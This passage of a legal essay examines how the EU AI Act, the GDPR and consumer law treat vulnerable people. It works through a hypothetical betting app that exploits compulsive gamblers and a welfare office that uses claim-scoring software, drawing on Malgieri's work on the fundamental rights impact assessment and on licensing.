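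For the well-paid adult, this leaves Article 5(1)(a). The closest example of manipulation in the European Commission's guidelines is a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The betting app does something very similar when it infers compulsion and times its free bets accordingly. The company would reply that free bets are ordinary advertising, which recital 29 does not treat as manipulative in itself. That defence is weak if the company hides what it infers, and would be stronger if customers knew about the timing and could switch it off. Even then, the ban can cover techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

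Neither ban prevents the company from detecting compulsive play in order to stop sending offers or suggest a break, because both depend on how the company uses the prediction.

### What the GDPR and consumer law might catch

The GDPR has no closed list of causes of vulnerability, so it also protects the well-paid adult. It applies without proof of distorted behaviour or significant harm. The company needs a legal basis for profiling its customers, most obviously consent or its own legitimate interests. But someone who cannot resist betting can hardly consent freely to offers that exploit this, and the company's interest in selling more bets is unlikely to outweigh the customer's interests. If the software in effect identifies a gambling disorder, the prediction may also count as health data, like the stress scores in the earlier example.

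The European Commission cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the Court of Justice required consent for personalised advertising based on data from outside the social network. A betting company that uses only its own records could argue that its situation is different. The GDPR also barely constrains a firm that develops and sells the software but never processes customers' data itself. But the AI Act's bans apply to that firm as soon as it puts the system on the market.

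The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also protects consumers by prohibiting misleading and aggressive selling, whether or not it causes significant harm. Its list of vulnerable consumers includes people with a mental infirmity, a category that may fit a compulsive gambler better than any in Article 5(1)(b).

### What private lawsuits could add

All these routes require someone to investigate particular customers and offers. Bello y Villarino doubts that regulators can do this for hundreds or thousands of AI systems and suggests that they learn from civil courts, which regularly decide whether one party took unfair advantage of another.

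The model is a 1908 Spanish law against usury, the *Ley Azcárate*, which is still in force. A court can annul a loan if the interest is far above the normal rate and clearly disproportionate, and the borrower then repays only the principal. A lender who loses three such cases must also pay a fine to the state. If a similar law applied to betting, customers could sue over their own losses, alone or in a collective action, and repeated judgments against one company would prompt the market surveillance authority to investigate it. The judgments would also help other companies distinguish persuasion from exploitation.

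Bello y Villarino believes that national courts should hear claims based on the AI Act, but acknowledges that most scholars seem to disagree. The proposal does not depend on courts hearing such claims, because lawsuits under ordinary contract or consumer law would be enough to give regulators evidence. The article does not recommend letting private parties enforce Article 5(1)(b) directly, which might distort the market.

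Unlike borrowers, who know their interest rate, gamblers do not know why an offer arrived at midnight, so few would realise they had a case without access to the company's data. Collective actions by consumer organisations might work better, particularly if they could use donated data like Australia's.

### Enforcement and changes up to December 2026

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the bans can complain to a market surveillance authority, which can also act on its own initiative. News coverage up to early December 2026 includes no decision under Article 5(1)(a) or (b), although a national court may have applied one of them without attracting attention. Euronews' October article *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerns incidents at AI labs, not the exploitation of consumers. For now, the Commission's examples are the best guide to what the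 two bans cover, but no one has tested them against a company that disputes the facts.

The 2026 amendment did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. It added two points to Article 5 that ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission counts the two points as a single ban, the ninth. A provider breaches it if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

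This helps some victims of gender-based violence, one of the groups that Malgieri found missing. They do not have to prove that they are vulnerable, that anyone distorted their behaviour or that the harm was significant. Legislators could treat gambling the same way, by prohibiting offers timed to signs of compulsive play, whoever the player is.

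## How should vulnerability count when the AI Act sorts systems by risk?

The betting app would also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Act classifies most stand-alone AI systems by what people use them for, and gambling is not among the uses it lists as high-risk. The app's risk level is therefore the same whether its customers bet five euros a month or are about to lose their homes. Likewise, recruitment software is high-risk even if every applicant already has a good job.

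Vulnerability depends on the person and on that person's relationship with whoever uses the system, so a list of uses can capture it only roughly. Much of Malgieri's writing on the Act is about where else vulnerability can count.

### Power imbalance in Article 7

Malgieri finds the Act's fullest concept of vulnerability in Article 7(2)(h), one of eleven criteria that the European Commission must consider before it adds a use to the high-risk list. The Commission must assess how far there is an imbalance of power, or how far the people at risk are "in a vulnerable position in relation to the deployer", for reasons such as status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, or age.

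Malgieri's 2024 post for Oxford University Press draws a lot from this wording. "The extent to which" makes vulnerability a matter of degree, and "vulnerable position" describes a circumstance rather than a kind of person. The position exists in relation to someone else, and it can come from the weaker party's lack of knowledge, the stronger party's authority, or social conditions. The words "in particular" leave room for other causes. This reading is close to Luna's layers, and the text supports it well. Galli and Novelli also find the relational account promising but object that the Act does not clarify whether or how AI changes the relation.

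The Act's existing list of high-risk uses already takes some account of vulnerability. Recital 58 describes people who apply for or receive essential public benefits as typically dependent on them, and recital 60 makes a similar point about migrants and asylum seekers. The list therefore reflects the legislators' estimate of how vulnerable people typically are in each situation, and doesn't distinguish a claimant who has savings from one who has none. Dadà's *Vulnerability. Some Remarks on the Role of Vulnerability in the AI Act* (2024) criticises the Act for mostly treating vulnerability as a feature of particular people, and argues that its risk-based approach only partly makes up for the lack of a universal sense of vulnerability.

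Article 7(2)(h) also has little immediate effect. The Commission applies it when deciding whether to add a type of use to the list. The Commission can add uses only within the eight areas the Act already covers, and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Software that ranks prospective tenants for private landlords might fit under essential services. The betting app would not fit in any area, however much power the company has over its customers, so legislators would have to create a new one.

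### The Act's other references to vulnerability

Other articles of the Act mention vulnerability in duties that apply more directly. Transformative Private Law criticises these references as scattered across different contexts. Their wording does differ from one article to the next.

| Provision | Who has to act | Whose vulnerability counts |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Providers of high-risk systems | People under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups |
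| Article 27, fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance | Not mentioned |
| Article 60, real-world testing | Providers testing high-risk systems | Groups vulnerable because of age or disability |
| Article 79, market surveillance | National authorities | "Vulnerable groups", undefined |
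| Article 95, codes of conduct | Anyone who chooses to sign up | Vulnerable people and groups |

Malgieri's post describes some of these provisions inaccurately. It cites the article on codes of conduct as Article 90 and does not mention that the codes are voluntary. It also links Article 60 to regulatory sandboxes (test environments supervised by an authority), but the article covers testing outside them.

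That makes the narrow wording of Article 60 more worrying. A provider that wants to test benefits software on real claimants normally needs their freely given consent, but people who depend on the benefit may be afraid to refuse. Yet Article 60 requires special protection only for people vulnerable because of age or disability.

Article 79 is broader, because an authority can investigate any AI system that presents a risk, and must pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. But the authority then checks whether the system complies with the Act, and little in the Act besides the bans applies to the betting app.

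In *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act*, Rebrean and Malgieri (2025) try to make the Act's references to vulnerability coherent. According to Leiden University's *eLaw presents two papers on fairness and vulnerability in AI*, they use vulnerability theory to propose a multi-layered interpretation, which could guide how authorities apply the Act's bans, high-risk requirements and enforcement rules.

### The FRIA and the Hub's appeal

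Article 27 does not go as far as Malgieri's post, which also states that deployers must analyse and mitigate vulnerabilities in the FRIA. Deployers must identify the people and groups the system is likely to affect in the specific context and describe the "risks of harm likely to have an impact" on them, a phrase that Pandit and Rintamäki (2025) discuss in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*. They must also describe what they will do if those risks materialise, but need not describe how they will prevent them.

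Malgieri's description fits the European Parliament's 2023 draft better than the final text, because the draft specifically mentioned harm to marginalised people and vulnerable groups. It still works as an interpretation of the final text, since a deployer can hardly describe the risks to people in context without considering how much those people depend on the outcome.

The Hub had campaigned to keep Parliament's version. In September 2023, Malgieri, Alessandro Mantelero of the Polytechnic University of Turin and the Hub's Vincenzo Tiani launched an appeal, as Tafani reported in *Urgent appeal to approve a solid Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment*. More than 150 professors had signed it by the end of the month, according to ANSA (2023). They feared that negotiators would weaken the FRIA, and they made four demands:

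- clear parameters for assessing the impact on fundamental rights
- public summaries of the results
- participation of the people affected, especially those in a vulnerable position
- involvement of independent public authorities in the assessment or in audits

The final Act only partly meets these demands. Public authorities must enter a summary of their FRIA in an EU database, but banks and insurers need not. Deployers must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but do not need its approval. Only a recital mentions participation, as something deployers could arrange where appropriate.

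The signatories also wanted the duty to cover private deployers of high-risk systems, but most of these are now exempt. A private employer that uses recruitment software does not have to carry out a FRIA, although its applicants may badly need the job. The FRIA requirement survived the negotiations, but nothing published shows how much the appeal contributed.

### Duties that grow with power

Malgieri (2025), in *Scalable Fairness*, gives a reason to expect more from some deployers than from others. He defines power as the ability to grant or deny what people require for their basic needs and rights when they have few or no alternatives. The more people depend on a deployer in this way, the more power it has over them and the greater its duty to be fair.

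The article divides relationships into five layers. Strangers on a pavement only have to avoid harming each other. Parties to an ordinary contract must act in good faith, and professionals must also avoid misleading or manipulating their customers. Dominant online platforms have to protect their users' fundamental rights, including against other users. The state has the most power, particularly over welfare and healthcare, so it must actively enforce people's rights.

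Malgieri presents this theory as a way to organise existing law. His best evidence is that the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act all require impact assessments where the imbalance of power tends to be large. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) fits the theory only partly, because it covers public bodies, as the theory would suggest, but leaves out large private employers.

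The theory's legal basis is also stronger in the GDPR, where fairness is a binding principle, than in the AI Act, where Malgieri has to rely mainly on a recital. This difference hardly matters for a welfare office, which processes personal data and so must also comply with the GDPR.

A bigger difficulty is that Malgieri assigns the layers by type of counterparty. The state is always in the most demanding layer, whether it is deciding on a fishing licence or someone's only income. If dependence is the measure, these decisions should carry very different duties. The theory would then need the person-by-person analysis that the Act's list of uses avoids.

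### How severe is an interference with a right?

The appeal's first demand was for clear parameters, and Malgieri has since tried to supply them. This is difficult because lawyers usually ask whether someone has violated a right, while risk analysts ask how likely and how severe a harm would be. Niels van Dijk, the director of VUB's DPIALab, signed the appeal, but in 2015 he and two co-authors had warned that merging risks and rights could change the meaning of both.

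Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, treat interference with a right as a spectrum that runs from no significant effect to a violation. They assess its severity in three ways:

- **The law.** How seriously does the law treat the infringement? Can someone undo it, how long does it last, how many people could it involve, and how many rules does it break?
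- **Perception.** How serious do society, the affected groups and the individuals themselves consider it?
- **Consequences.** What does it cost people in money, time, health, relationships and opportunities, and can they recover?

Vulnerability counts mainly in the first two. A clear imbalance of power makes an infringement more serious in law, for example when the victim is an employee or a patient, or when the infringement happens in public administration. Marginalised groups also help judge how severe it is. But before a system is in use, the assessor can only ask people who resemble those it will affect, and some of them may not realise that a system could interfere with their rights.

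Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) had already set out elements for a model template. Malgieri and Santos accept Mantelero's factors, such as intensity and duration, but find them too abstract to apply. They offer a more concrete list of items that an assessor can rate low, medium or high.

This partly answers Winau's objection that layers do not add up to a risk level. Assessors now know better what to look for, but they still have no rule for adding up their ratings. Malgieri and Santos reject adding them up because the factors are interconnected. That is sensible advice for a court, which can weigh everything afterwards, but less helpful to an organisation deciding whether it may switch on a system next month.

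Their method also starts from an infringement of a legal rule, so it is unclear what they would measure if a benefits system followed every rule and still left people without money for weeks.

### A welfare office checks its claimants

Decisions about who receives public benefits are among the sensitive uses where AI can profoundly affect fundamental rights, according to FRA (2025), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. A hypothetical city office pays 10,000 people a housing benefit of 500 euros a month, and buys software that scores each claim for the likelihood of an error. When a score is high, an official suspends the payment for a month while the claimant sends in more documents. The office suspends payments on 300 claims a year, and 200 of those claims turn out to be correct.

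The system is high-risk because it helps a public authority decide whether to reduce or withdraw an essential benefit. The Act has an exception for systems that do not significantly influence decisions, such as software that only sorts incoming letters. But this exception never applies to profiling, which includes scoring people's claims.

The 200 include a retired teacher with savings and a cleaner with none. The cleaner reads the local language poorly, and her hours change every week, which the software treats as a sign of error. The teacher is annoyed for a month, while the cleaner misses her rent. She also doesn't understand the letter asking for documents, so she waits even longer for her money. This is a cascade in Luna's sense because one layer of vulnerability makes another worse.

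| | What the risk category requires | What a layered assessment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | A FRIA that covers the people affected and the specific risks of harm to them | Find out who could not pay the rent without the benefit; consult claimants' organisations |
| A high score | Oversight by a competent person | No suspension until an official has spoken to the claimant |
| Information | Tell claimants that the office uses the system; explain its role in a decision on request | Explain every suspension without a request, in a language the claimant understands |
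| A mistake | Arrangements for complaints | Emergency payments, and help with late fees |

Malgieri and Santos distinguish between whether an infringement can be reversed and whether its consequences can. If a benefits office wrongly suspends payments to only 2% of claimants, it can reverse the suspensions by paying the arrears, but it cannot reverse an eviction caused by the missed payments. In this example, that difference matters more than the error rate.

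The safeguards in the right-hand column can apply to all claimants, but they have drawbacks. If the office kept paying everyone during its checks, it would overpay about 50,000 euros a year to the 100 people whose claims really were wrong. Recovering the money could leave some of them in debt, so the safeguard might create a new layer of vulnerability. Repayment in small instalments would reduce that problem.

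Article 27 probably does not oblige the office to do everything in that column, but the office is free to do so. Gill-Pedro (2025) argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that the FRIA is a minimum standard and that public authorities may examine a system more rigorously or decide against using it.

The way the office groups people also matters in the cleaner's case. It might find acceptable error rates for migrants and for people with irregular incomes, but miss a much higher rate among migrants with irregular incomes. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, examine the FRIA through intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages combine into something no single category describes. They also argue that AI can affect more rights than the 23 they find in the Act.

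Using either intersectionality or layers, the office would look at combinations. Intersectionality focuses more on structures such as racism and sexism, while layers can also include something as temporary as a late pay cheque. Both approaches have a practical limit, because splitting 200 mistakes across many combinations leaves only a few cases in each.

### Can an assessor find vulnerabilities that keep changing?

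Rossi, Carli and colleagues, in *Who is vulnerable to deceptive design patterns?*, give the best evidence that vulnerability is difficult to account for when assessing risk. They study dark patterns and, much as risk analysts would, divide vulnerability into how easily a design influences someone and how badly it can hurt them. Both depend on personal, social and wider factors. They conclude that this variety complicates risk assessment in practice, and they do not claim to have a ready-made solution.

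The problem is worse for a shopping website, which has to guess whether an anonymous visitor is tired or upset, than for the welfare office. The office already knows claimants' incomes and household sizes, and dependence on a benefit usually lasts for months. Like the employer in the stress example, the office can also plan for vulnerable people without knowing who they are.

Vulnerabilities that the system creates are harder to plan for. Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, human vulnerability and multi-level resilience*, argues that AI can create new vulnerabilities through its inferences and predictions. For example, officials might start to distrust a claimant whom the software has flagged twice, even if both flags were wrong. No assessment before launch is certain to reveal this. Article 27 requires deployers to update a FRIA when they consider that something relevant has changed,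 but an office will not notice such effects unless it looks for them.

Fixed groups would be easier to work with, but they produce errors of their own. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on humanlike AI, draws on research ethics to describe two. When extra protection depends on belonging to a vulnerable group, some people face restrictions they do not need, and others get no help because they fit no category. For example, a rule that protected only pensioners and disabled claimants would cover the teacher but not the cleaner.

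### Legal certainty and licensing

Case-by-case analysis also makes the law less predictable. A software company has to know before it sells a product whether the high-risk duties apply. If the answer depended on how vulnerable the eventual users were, the same product could be high-risk in a poor city and not in a rich one. This is a strong argument for classifying systems by type of use.

This is a weaker argument against considering vulnerability once the duties apply. The welfare office would know that it must carry out a FRIA and would be unsure only how thorough to be. The Act requires the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to provide a template questionnaire. Including a question such as "What happens to someone who receives no payment for a month?" would remove some of that uncertainty. The remaining drawback is that people affected by unlisted uses get no benefit from the high-risk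 duties, however vulnerable they are.

Self-assessment is a weak point of the AI Act, as it is of the GDPR. In the Brussels Privacy Hub working paper *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), Malgieri and Pasquale proposed reversing the burden of proof. High-risk AI would be unlawful by default until its developer convinced an authority that it was fair, accurate and not discriminatory or manipulative. The final Act requires a conformity assessment before sale, but providers of most stand-alone systems, including the welfare software, carry it out themselves.

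In the later version, *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), Malgieri and Pasquale also criticise the draft Act's list of high-risk systems as rigid, although they use the draft's definition of high risk in their own proposal. They accept that licensing everything at once may be unworkable and suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices.

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority took action against ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika. Malgieri and Pasquale consider this justified, but point out that many users had come to rely on the systems and suffered when they lost access. A regulator that intervenes late may therefore harm people whether it acts or not. They cite mainly press coverage of Replika as evidence of users' distress, and this does not show how common the distress was.

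Banning the welfare software after several years of use could cause similar trouble if the office no longer had enough staff to check claims by hand. Requiring a licence would move the decision to before anyone depended on the system. But the licensing authority would be judging a product for use in many cities and could not know how many tenants in this one have no savings, so the office would still have to find that out.
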